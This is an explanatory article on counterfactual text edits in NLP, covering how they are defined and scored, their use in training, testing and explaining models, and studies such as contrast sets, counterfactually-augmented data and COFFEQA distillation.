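# What makes a good counterfactual for evaluating NLP models, and how the answer depends on its use

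## What a counterfactual text is and how it is scored

A counterfactual text is an edited version of an existing text that shows what would change if the text had been different. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use counterfactuals to train and test language models, explain their predictions, check the accounts that models generate of their own decisions, look for unfair treatment and estimate causal effects. Papers usually write $x$ for the original text and $x'$ for the counterfactual. The generator is the person, program or language model that writes $x'$.

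*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces counterfactuals to the philosopher David Lewis, who held in 1973 that "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the closest possible world in which A holds. A year later, the statistician Donald Rubin defined a causal effect as the difference between the outcomes with and without an intervention. The first counterfactual explanations of classifiers were for documents. In 2014, David Martens and Foster Provost explained why a model had labelled a website as adult content by naming the words whose absence would have changed the label. Shmueli and colleagues define a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue or unrealised. In NLP, the "if" is an edit to the text, but the "then" is less settled because an edit can change three different things.

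An edit to a text can change the correct label, which is the answer a competent human reader would give. It can also change the predicted label, which is the answer the model under study outputs, right or wrong. An edit can also change a fact or attribute in the text, such as who ate a meal or what the meal was like, without changing either label.

### One review, five rewrites

A model is given the restaurant review "My wife loved the soup, but the service was slow" and has to say whether the reviewer's opinion of the service is positive or negative. The correct label is negative. Suppose the model has learned a shortcut, answering "negative" whenever a review contains the word "but" and "positive" otherwise. It labels this review correctly, but for a bad reason. Each of the main uses of counterfactuals calls for a different rewrite of this review.

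| Use | Rewrite | What the user wants from it |
|---|---|---|
| Training or testing a model | My wife loved the soup, and the service was quick. | The correct label changes |
| Explaining a prediction | My wife loved the soup, and the service was slow. | The predicted label changes |
| Checking a model's account of itself | My wife loved the soup, but the service was quick. | The predicted label changes if the model's account is true |
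| Looking for unfair treatment | My husband loved the soup, but the service was slow. | The correct label stays; a fair model's predicted label stays too |
| Estimating a causal effect | My wife hated the soup, and the service was slow. | The rest of the text fits the new opinion of the soup |

Of the five rewrites, the explanatory one is the most informative about this model because it isolates the word the prediction depends on. It would do harm as training data, because the service is still slow and adding the sentence with the label "positive" would teach the model something false.

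The rewrite in the third row is one the model might give if asked for an edit that would change its answer. The edit seems sensible. However, it keeps the word "but", so the model still answers "negative", and its explanation of its own behavior is wrong.

Replacing "wife" with "husband" leaves the predicted label "negative", as it should. If the label had changed, the researcher would have found a fault in the model, and the edit would have been just as good.

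The causal rewrite can require changing more than one word. Swapping only "loved" for "hated" gives "My wife hated the soup, but the service was slow", which a diner would be unlikely to write because "but" no longer marks a contrast. A careful editor would change that word too, and the model then predicts "positive". So changing the diner's opinion of the soup has no effect on the model's prediction under the bare swap but reverses it under the coherent rewrite.

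Shmueli and colleagues use their definition to distinguish explanation from causal inference. Explaining a prediction means fixing the "then" and searching for an "if" that brings it about, whereas estimating a causal effect means fixing the "if" in advance and measuring the "then". A counterfactual must therefore change the label to succeed as an explanation, but in causal inference, whether the label changes is the result being measured.

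### The usual definition, and the use it assumes

The most widely used formulation treats a counterfactual as the solution to a search problem. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, reviewed 66 studies and give it in this form, with $f$ for a trained model and $y'$ for a label other than the one the model gave to $x$:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

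The counterfactual is the text closest to the original among all texts that the model gives the target label. This text plays the role of the closest possible world in Lewis's account of counterfactuals.

With the shortcut model as $f$ and "positive" as the target, the explanatory rewrite satisfies the formula by changing one word, "but" to "and". The training rewrite also meets the constraint, but it changes two words, so it is not the smallest edit. The "husband" rewrite fails the constraint and would meet it only if the model were unfair. The formula therefore fits one of the five uses, explanation, because its constraint refers to the predicted label and not the correct one. It does so because researchers first proposed the definition to explain decisions about data in tables, such as loan applications.

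Wang and colleagues do not apply the formula strictly. Their 66 studies include collections that people wrote by hand to change the correct label, without using a model $f$. They also say in an appendix that a counterfactual should ideally change both the human's answer and the model's, which the formula does not require.

They add four properties that researchers commonly want:

- validity: the counterfactual receives the desired label;
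- proximity: it keeps most of the original and alters only the critical words;
- diversity: several counterfactuals of one text reach the target in different ways;
- fluency: the text is grammatical, meaningful and coherent.

Other papers choose their criteria to suit their purpose. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) presents one generator for many uses. Its criteria are closeness, fluency, diversity and control over the kind of change, and none concerns the label. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) has a narrower purpose. It deals with reviews that judge several things at once, like the soup review, and requires the opinion of one aspect to flip while every other opinion stays the same. Similarity of meaning and fluency must exceed set thresholds, the edit must stay under a set size, and the text must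 not contradict itself. The size of the edit is mainly a limit here, whereas Wang and colleagues' formula minimises it. A classifier still decides whether the opinion has flipped. If that classifier were the shortcut model, it would count "and the service was slow" as praise of the service.

### Four scores

**Flip rate.** The score for validity is the share of counterfactuals whose label changes as intended. For $N$ counterfactuals,

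$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat f(x'_i) = y'_i\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not, and $\hat f$ is the judge, the person or model that decides which label the counterfactual has. Take the first three rewrites in the table, all aimed at "positive". The shortcut model gives that label to the two containing "and", so the flip rate on the predicted label is 2/3. A human reader gives it to the two containing "quick", so the flip rate on the correct label is also 2/3. The figures agree, yet only one rewrite counts towards both.

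Papers differ in which model they use to judge a counterfactual. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) uses the model whose prediction it explains. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate, ready-made classifier to assess validity in general. *Macro* (2026), a study of counterfactual explanations in several languages, uses the same model to write and judge the counterfactual.

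Papers also differ, to a smaller degree, in which label changes they count as a success. *Macro* and *iFlip* (2026), which presents a method for refining counterfactuals through feedback, accept any change of predicted label, whereas the formula above requires a particular target label. The two rules are equivalent when there are only two labels, but not in natural language inference (NLI), the task of saying whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. If an edit is meant to produce "contradiction" but produces "neutral" instead, it succeeds under the first rule and fails under the second.

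**Edit distance.** Minimality, the requirement that an edit be as small as possible, usually comes down to counting words. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns $x$ into $x'$. Ross and colleagues divide it by the length of the original:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(x, x')}{|x|}$$

The soup review has ten words. The training rewrite replaces two of them and scores 0.2, while the explanatory rewrite replaces one and scores 0.1.

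The normalised score depends heavily on the length of the text. Treviso and colleagues measured human-written counterfactuals and found an average of 0.14 for film reviews and 0.42 for NLI sentences. The original reviews had about 184 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the sentences 7.5, so the editors changed about 26 tokens in a review and three in a sentence, even though the score for reviews is a third of the score for sentences.

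Some recent papers measure minimality by meaning instead. *iFlip* and *Macro* turn both texts into sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained model assigns so that similar sentences get similar lists. *iFlip* compares the two lists by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(x, x') = \frac{e(x)\cdot e(x')}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(x')\rVert}$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of $x$. This is a different quantity from edit distance, although both go by the name of minimality. Inserting "not" costs one word and can reverse a sentence. A paraphrase can replace nearly every word and leave the meaning alone.

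**Fluency.** Two automatic scores stand in for a human reader's sense that a text is natural, grammatical writing. The commoner is perplexity. A language model reads the counterfactual from left to right and assigns each token $t_i$ a probability given the tokens before it. For $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x') = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right]$$

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Its perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. If an edit changes only the last token, to one with probability 1/1024, perplexity rises to 16. Text with lower perplexity counts as more fluent. Perplexity has no fixed scale, because it depends on the model used to compute it and on the kind of text. Under GPT-2 large, the older language model that Treviso and colleagues used, the original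 film reviews averaged 66.5 and people's edits of them averaged 72.9.

Ross and colleagues avoid the question of scale by comparing each counterfactual with its own original. They use a masked language model, which guesses a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. For a text of $n$ tokens they make $n$ copies, hide a different token in each, and average the model's loss, a number that grows as the true token becomes less probable:

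$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid x \text{ without } t_i), \qquad \text{loss ratio} = \frac{\ell(x')}{\ell(x)}$$

The ideal ratio is 1, which means the edit made the text neither harder nor easier to predict. If the original has a loss of 2.0 and the counterfactual has a loss of 2.2, the ratio is 1.1. Unlike raw perplexity, the ratio doesn't get worse just because the original was already odd. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, the average ratio was between 0.97 and 0.98 on film reviews, newsgroup posts and reading-comprehension questions, so the edited texts were on average very slightly easier to predict than the originals.

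Both scores measure how probable a text is under a language model. This is only a rough guide to plausibility, which is whether the text describes something that could occur in its domain. For example, "The service was slow because the waiters were asleep" is correct English but an unlikely complaint.

**Diversity.** When a generator offers several counterfactuals of one text, users often want them to differ. For $K$ counterfactuals Wang and colleagues give the average distance over all pairs:

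$$\text{diversity} = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{dist}(x'_i, x'_j)$$

Among the first three rewrites of the soup review, two pairs differ by one word in ten and the third pair differs by two. Diversity is therefore (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.13. Counting words this way treats "quick", "fast" and "prompt" as different in meaning, so some researchers use an embedding-based distance instead.

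Many papers report self-BLEU instead. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and self-BLEU averages it over the counterfactuals of one text. High values mean repetition, so lower is better, but the score should be reported with the counterfactuals' distance from the original text. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, GPT-2 without special training had a self-BLEU of 0.18, against 0.34 for their own generator. GPT-2's counterfactuals were more diverse because they kept little of the original, with an edit distance of 0.70, against 0.25 for the other generator.

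Authors also omit diversity more readily than any other score. *iFlip*, *Macro* and *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), a study of models compressed to save memory, each use three automatic scores: flips of the predicted label, fluency and closeness to the original. These scores suit a single explanation of a single prediction, but they would be a poor guide for someone assembling training data. Even without diversity, they can conflict with one another.

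### How people and programs make counterfactuals

The oldest way to produce counterfactuals is to write them by hand. Annotators receive a text, a target label and instructions to change the text as little as possible, and other annotators check the result. Wang and colleagues cite figures of four to five minutes and about 80 cents per counterfactual.

Another family of methods finds and replaces the words that most influence a model's prediction. Ross and colleagues' MiCE, for instance, uses the gradients of the model under study to measure how strongly each token affects a label. It masks the most influential tokens, and a second model, given the target label, fills the gaps. MiCE searches over how much text to mask and stops at the first edit that changes the prediction. Other researchers train a generator end to end to balance changing the label against staying close to the original text.

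The newest approach is to ask a large language model for the edit, with or without worked examples in the prompt. This is cheap and needs no training. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), which examines counterfactuals in several languages, reports that typical failures include returning the original unchanged, only inserting a negation, and writing statements that contradict the original or make no sense beside it.

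### Adversarial examples and style transfer

An adversarial example is a small edit that causes a model to give a wrong answer. It fits the formula of Wang and colleagues as well as a counterfactual explanation does, and on images the same method can produce both, so some researchers treat them as the same thing. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that they differ in their relation to the true label and in how far from the original they can be.

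For text, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) defines a counterfactual as an edit that changes the correct label and an adversarial example as one that doesn't. By this definition, "My wife loved the soup, and the service was slow" is an adversarial example, because the edit changes the model's answer but not a human reader's. Under the formula of Wang and colleagues, the same sentence is the best possible counterfactual. A broader usage, which counts any edit made to see its effect as a counterfactual, avoids this disagreement over terms, but authors then have to say each time which label changed.

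Style transfer rewrites a text in a different style, such as a more formal or more polite one. "The soup delighted my wife; the staff, regrettably, kept us waiting" would be an acceptable rewrite. Style transfer may change almost every word, whereas a counterfactual normally stays close enough to the original for a reader to tell which change made the difference. Wang and colleagues treat the two tasks as the same when a style-transfer study also requires minimal edits.

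### The several meanings of "consistency"

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, warn that NLP researchers use the word "consistency" for different concepts. Their own subject is contrast-set consistency. A contrast set is a test item together with close edits of it, most of which have different correct labels. One of their examples asks whether the plant genus Marsilea or Brabejum has more species, and then which has less. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) counts a model as consistent on such a set only if it gets every member right. Over a collection $\mathcal{B}$ of contrast sets,

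$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\{B \in \mathcal{B} : f(x) = y(x) \text{ for every } x \in B\}\right|}{|\mathcal{B}|}$$

where $y(x)$ is the correct label. Accuracy does not determine this number. With ten items in five pairs, a model that answers seven items correctly may have completed two pairs or three. Much also depends on the edits. The shortcut model gets both the soup review and "and the service was quick" right, so that pair makes it look sound. Pair the review with "but the service was quick" and the model fails.

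For a generator, consistency means not producing contradictions. Rafiuddin and colleagues give the example of a laptop review in which "nice and smooth" becomes "poor and smooth", so the review both criticizes and praises the trackpad. They also use the term "non-target consistency" to mean that an edit leaves other opinions unchanged. For example, a restaurant review that praises the soup should still praise it after an edit makes the opinion of the service more positive.

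In work on stories, the word describes a text whose parts fit together. For *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019), crowdworkers changed the second sentence of a short story, and others rewrote the ending to restore what the paper calls "narrative consistency". Changing "loved" to "hated" in the soup review requires a smaller repair of the same kind, removing "but".

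## Training and testing models: the correct answer must change

A model can score well on a test without having learned the task. For example, each item in SNLI, a large NLI dataset, pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label describes how the premise bears on the hypothesis. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* notes that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs labeled "entailment", so a model can rule out that label without comparing the two sentences. New test items from the same source contain the same pattern, so a model that uses this shortcut still scores well on them.

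A counterfactual that changes the correct label but keeps most of the text can expose the shortcut. For example, the soup review and the edit "My wife loved the soup, but the service was quick" share nine of their ten words. A model that relies only on those nine words gives both reviews the same answer, so it must get one wrong. The researcher does not have to guess which shortcut the model has learned. An edit that keeps the correct label cannot expose the shortcut this way, because a model that answers "negative" to every review would pass.

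The same pairs are useful in training. If every review in a collection has a partner with the opposite label, a word that the editors never touch appears equally often with both labels. For such a word $w$,

$$P(\text{positive} \mid w) = P(\text{negative} \mid w) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and a model gains nothing by relying on it alone.

### Crowdworkers' edits of reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowdworkers to write such pairs. They told the workers to make a new label apply, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. In IMDb film reviews, which were either positive or negative, workers swapped adjectives, put sarcastic quotation marks around praise or changed a rating from three stars to eight. In SNLI sentence pairs, they rewrote either the premise or the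 hypothesis, once for each of the two other labels.

The researchers read every edited review over four weeks and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. For SNLI, three other workers checked each label, and the team discarded about 9% of the data. Workers were paid 65 cents per edit, which took four or five minutes, and 15 cents per check. The study cost $10,778 in total.

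When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about a quarter, and by less in long reviews. The instruction to avoid unnecessary changes therefore allows many acceptable edits.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on one version of the reviews and tested them on the other. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two of their models: a support vector machine (SVM), which here weighs individual words, and BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018.

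| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The SVM's accuracy fell to chance on edited reviews. Training on edited reviews alone reversed the problem, because edited reviews contain their own shortcuts. If "horror" is associated with bad reviews in the original data, and editors keep the word while reversing the verdict, it becomes associated with good reviews in the edited data. The association cancels only when the two sets are combined. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, training on the mixture lowered each model's accuracy on the original test set by less than two points and raised the SVM's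 accuracy on the edited test set by 33 points. Models trained on the mixture also did better on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp text in almost all cases, though the benefit of such training depends on how varied the edits are.

The NLI data isolate a shortcut more cleanly, because the premise can change while the hypothesis stays fixed. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier on hypotheses alone. It labelled 69% of ordinary SNLI pairs correctly, against about 35% for always giving the most common label, but only 15.4% of pairs with rewritten premises. A score this low is expected, because the classifier repeats its old answer when the hypothesis is unchanged, while the two rewritten premises make the other two labels correct. Its answer is therefore wrong on both rewrites of the 69% of pairs it originally labelled correctly and right on one of the two rewrites of the other 31%, which gives an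 expected accuracy of 0.31/2, or 15.5%.

BERT saw both sentences and had trained on 500,000 SNLI pairs, but it still fell from 90.4% to 54.3% when the premise changed.

Shortcuts don't explain all of these drops. BERT could tell original reviews from edited ones 77.3% of the time, so the editors left traces. A model may therefore do worse on edited text partly because the writing is unfamiliar. On film reviews BERT lost only about five points, which suggests that broad pretraining had already made it less dependent on the shortcuts in this dataset.

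### Contrast sets and the local decision boundary

Crowdworkers can judge whether a review is positive, but they may not know what a dataset's designers wanted it to test. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al.) therefore recommends that the designers write the edits. They first list the skills the dataset should cover, then take items from the test set and make a small edit to each that bears on a listed skill, usually so that the correct label changes. In the paper's example for a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" becomes "They demanded talks with great urgency". The edit changes which word the "with" phrase modifies, from "talks" to "demanded".

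The theory behind contrast sets treats every possible text as a point with a correct label. The decision boundary is the division of these points by label, and the local decision boundary around a text $x$ is the part within a small distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

Here $y'$ is the correct label of $x'$, and $d$ measures how far apart two texts are. A contrast set is a sample from this neighbourhood. The researchers let experts decide what counts as a small but meaningful change instead of choosing a formula for $d$, so there is no limit on edit distance.

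Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes, but those for the parser took about 15. Six of the results appear below. All are percentages except DROP's first two figures, which are F1 scores and give partial credit for overlap with the right answer.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Contrast-set consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
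| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

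These models were strong in 2020 and their scores are now dated, but the comparison between the columns is still useful. Scores fell on all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. On IMDb, the experts edited the same test reviews as Kaushik and colleagues' crowdworkers. BERT lost 9.6 points on the experts' versions, while the best-trained BERT lost 4.9 on the crowdworkers' versions, so the choice of editor made a considerable difference.

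Harder questions could also lower a score. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 original items and their edits on each of four datasets. Nobody answered edits they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, their score fell by 6.8 points, while the model's fell by 15.1. Up to half of that model's drop may therefore come from harder questions.

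Failing a contrast set is stronger evidence than passing one. A failure shows that the model's decision boundary is wrong near the original text, but a model that passes may still fail on other small edits, because a contrast set includes only a few of them.

### How accuracy can stay high while consistency falls

Suppose a researcher writes ten contrast sets, each with one original review and three edits, for a total of 40 texts. Two models each label 36 correctly. Model A mislabels all four texts in one set because of the film's plot. Model B mislabels one text in each of four sets, wherever its shortcut gives the wrong answer.

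| | Accuracy | Sets with every text right | Contrast-set consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36/40 = 90% | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Model B | 36/40 = 90% | 6 of 10 | 60% |

In general, if every set has $k$ texts and the model's accuracy over all of them is $a$, then

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - k(1-a)\right) \;\le\; \text{consistency} \;\le\; a$$

For a given accuracy, consistency is highest when errors fill whole sets and lowest when each error falls in a different set. With pairs, 90% accuracy guarantees at least 80% consistency, but with sets of ten, consistency could be zero. A consistency score therefore means little without the set size.

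The parser's score shows that the measure can reveal a pattern that separate accuracies do not. Each contrast set was a pair, and the parser was right on 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edits. If these results had been independent, it would have been right on both sentences in about 30% of the pairs (0.647 × 0.460), but it was right on both in only 17.3%. It tended to be right on one sentence and wrong on its partner, as a parser would if it attached the phrase to the same word regardless of the phrase's meaning.

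### Why people supply the labels and the model stays out of the editing

A person has to supply or confirm the correct label, because it is defined as a human reader's answer. If the shortcut model from the soup example labelled the edits, it would get a perfect score on a test that used those labels, and training on them would strengthen the shortcut. Gardner and colleagues add that a program that could reliably edit texts so that their correct label changes would usually have to be able to do the task already.

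They also keep the person writing the edits from seeing the tested model's answers during the main work. An editor who sees them will tend to write edits that this particular model gets wrong, so the finished set will be a poor measure of other models. They do allow the editor to check the model's answers on a few early edits to find out which skills are worth testing.

Recent evidence on model-checked labels comes from minimal-pair tests, in which a language model should prefer the acceptable one of two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) had large language models check English and Quebec French pairs that people had already judged. Their main checker rejected some pairs that most human judges supported. Ten open models scored 18.9 points lower on those pairs than on the supported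 pairs it accepted. Deleting every pair it rejected raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random left accuracy unchanged. The checker had removed good pairs that other models found hard. The same can happen with contrast sets, which involve more than grammar, when the checker shares the weaknesses of the models under test.

A model can even fail to choose the answer that its own edit was meant to make correct. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked models to rewrite multiple-choice questions so that "none of the above" became correct, and some models then did not choose that option.

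### Edited questions and the models of 2026

Small edits that change the correct answer still expose failures in much newer models. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, which requires no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the edits. The 100 human participants did better on the edits, scoring 80.5%, compared with 50.5% on the originals.

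The shortcut here seems to be memory. A model that could reproduce a riddle more closely from its opening words was more likely to solve the original and more likely to fail the edited version. All the models ran without extended reasoning, so the scores do not measure how well they can do with it.

Similar errors occur in mathematics. The Monty Hall problem is a puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version in which switching is the wrong choice, but several models still answered "switch". *ReverseMath* (2026) reports that some models repeat the original answer after an edit has changed the question. One model derived the new answer, −1, and then replaced it with the old one, 20. This repetition was rarer on newer problem collections, which fits the idea that memorization causes it.

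A low consistency score can also have other causes. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote four reformulations of each of 350 logic questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3%. Only one kind of reformulation, adding a "not", reverses the answer, and the model answered 94.6% of those correctly. It did worst on contrapositives (turning "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P"), which keep the answer the same, with 72.4% correct. Most of the drop in score thus came from trouble with logical rewording. Not every model had this much trouble, and o4-mini, a model built for reasoning, got all five versions right for 96.9% of the questions.

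### When a model checks the edit

Because human editing is slow, researchers built automatic generators, which check labels automatically too. In *AutoCAD*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) still wanted the correct label to change, along with fluent text, minimal edits and variety across the dataset. Their program masks and refills the words that most influence a classifier, much as MiCE does. It then keeps only the results to which the classifier gives the new label.

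This last step replaces the correct label with a predicted one. The classifier learned from the original data, including its shortcuts. If the classifier were the shortcut model, this step would discard "but the service was quick", the edit most likely to fix that model. Wen and colleagues try to reduce this problem by editing only texts that the classifier labels correctly, but that would not help here, because the shortcut model labels the soup review correctly too.

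Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, move further from the original definition. They study distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, using only 16 to 256 examples. The task is to answer a question $Q$ from a passage $C$. GPT-4o-mini proposes a new answer $A'$ of the same type as the original answer $A$, such as another date or person. It then keeps the question the same and rewrites the passage as little as possible so that it supports $A'$.

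No person checks the result. Instead, the teacher reads the new passage $C'$, and two quantities describe how it responds. Answer agreement compares the teacher's answer $\hat{A}$ with the intended one by the overlap of their words:

$$\mathrm{AA} = \mathrm{F1}\left(\hat{A}(Q, C'),\, A'\right)$$

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two share no words. The contextual loss ratio measures how much the passage helps. It divides the teacher's loss $L$ on the intended answer with the passage by the loss without it:

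$$\mathrm{CLR} = \frac{L(A' \mid Q, C')}{L(A' \mid Q)}$$

A low ratio means that the teacher needed the passage to arrive at $A'$. Context-following difficulty (CFD) combines the two:

$$\mathrm{CFD} = \frac{\mathrm{CLR}}{\mathrm{AA} + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The program keeps a counterfactual if its CFD is at most 0.3.

Suppose a passage gives a restaurant's opening year as 1998, and the edit changes it to 2003. The teacher's loss for "2003" is 5.0 with the question alone and 0.5 with the edited passage, a ratio of 0.1. If the teacher answers "2003", agreement is 1, CFD is about 0.1 and the edit passes. If it answers "1998", agreement is 0, CFD is very large and the edit fails. An edit also fails if the teacher could have guessed the new answer without the passage. With losses of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, CFD is about 0.83 even though the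 answer is right. Because a single threshold covers both the ratio and agreement, a good score on one can make up for a poor score on the other. An edit whose answer only half matches the intended one, with an agreement of 0.5, still passes if the ratio is 0.1.

Kehelella and Dutta also give a geometric reason for keeping edits small. If each passage is represented as a point, each model has a boundary between the passages it answers with $A$ and those it answers with $A'$. If teacher and student both answer $A$ for one member of a pair and $A'$ for the other, both boundaries cross the line between the two points. When the points are at most $\alpha$ apart, the crossings are therefore within $\alpha$ of each other. If every point on either boundary is also within $\varepsilon$ of such a crossing, the greatest gap between the boundaries is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$. This limit is tighter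 when the edits are smaller and spread more widely. The result assumes that the student matches the teacher on every training pair, which real training only approaches.

Half of COFFEQA's training examples were counterfactuals, and the comparison method used the same total number of examples, all original. Under standard distillation, COFFEQA raised average F1 across five question-answering datasets and all training sizes from 66.42 to 69.27 for T5 students and from 66.21 to 67.72 for Qwen2.5 students. The gain reached 9.98 points on TriviaQA for T5 with 32 examples. Without the CFD check, generated counterfactuals generally brought smaller gains.

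The comparison favors COFFEQA more than it appears to. Both methods used the originals on which the teacher was least certain between its two most likely words, which Kehelella and Dutta had found to be the worst examples to learn from. In a separate test with 100 original examples, the least certain third gave an average F1 of about 66, and the other two thirds gave 72 to 73. COFFEQA's averages are all below 72. The training sizes differ, so this second comparison is rough, but choosing easier originals may help as much as adding counterfactuals.

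The CFD check also cannot distinguish a bad edit from a good one that the teacher fails to follow. On TriviaQA, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave exactly the right answer to 73.5% of the original test questions but only 31.5% of the counterfactual ones. Some of those failures may come from faulty passages and others from the teacher answering from memory. Kehelella and Dutta's examples include passages that support the new answer even though the teacher doesn't give it. Dropping such passages makes sense in distillation, where the student is supposed to copy the teacher, but someone testing the teacher would want to keep them.

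## Explaining a prediction: the model's answer must change

People who receive a decision from a model often want to know what would have led to a different one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000. The bank explains that it would have made the loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000. The applicant now knows why the application failed, can contest the decision if the income figure is wrong, and can see what to change before applying again. The bank does not have to describe the inside of its model, which may contain millions of variables.

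Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that would have produced the other decision. They hold the model $f$ fixed and search over its inputs:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $y'$ is the desired output. The first term shrinks as the output approaches $y'$, and the second grows as the input moves away from the original. The program raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. The usual definition for text is similar but replaces the first term with a strict condition.

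The counterfactual depends heavily on the distance $d$. In one experiment, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score. The researchers looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, one student with a GPA of 3.7 would have needed a GPA of −1.6, which is impossible. GPAs span a much smaller range than exam scores, so the formula treated even a huge change in GPA as small. Once the researchers adjusted for the spread of each variable, the same student's GPA changed only to 3.5, and most of the change was in the exam score. Edit distance avoids this problem of units, but it counts replacing "but" and replacing "slow" as equally large changes to a review.

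In the same experiment, the closest counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, so the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race is irrelevant, because it describes only one of the changes that would alter the answer.

### Why this answer and not that one?

The case for explaining by contrast comes from research on how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concludes that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened instead of something else, often something they had expected. He calls the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

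Whether an explanation is good depends on the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

A foil also makes a prediction easier to explain. To explain why a program labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", we only need to point out that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six. A complete explanation of "spider" would also have to cover eyes, wings and stingers.

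Philosophers disagree about how far this account extends. Miller notes that Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber deny that every why-question has an unstated foil, since people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks older theories could account for the ones that are. Counterfactual explanation depends only on the weaker claim that contrastive answers are easier to give and to use.

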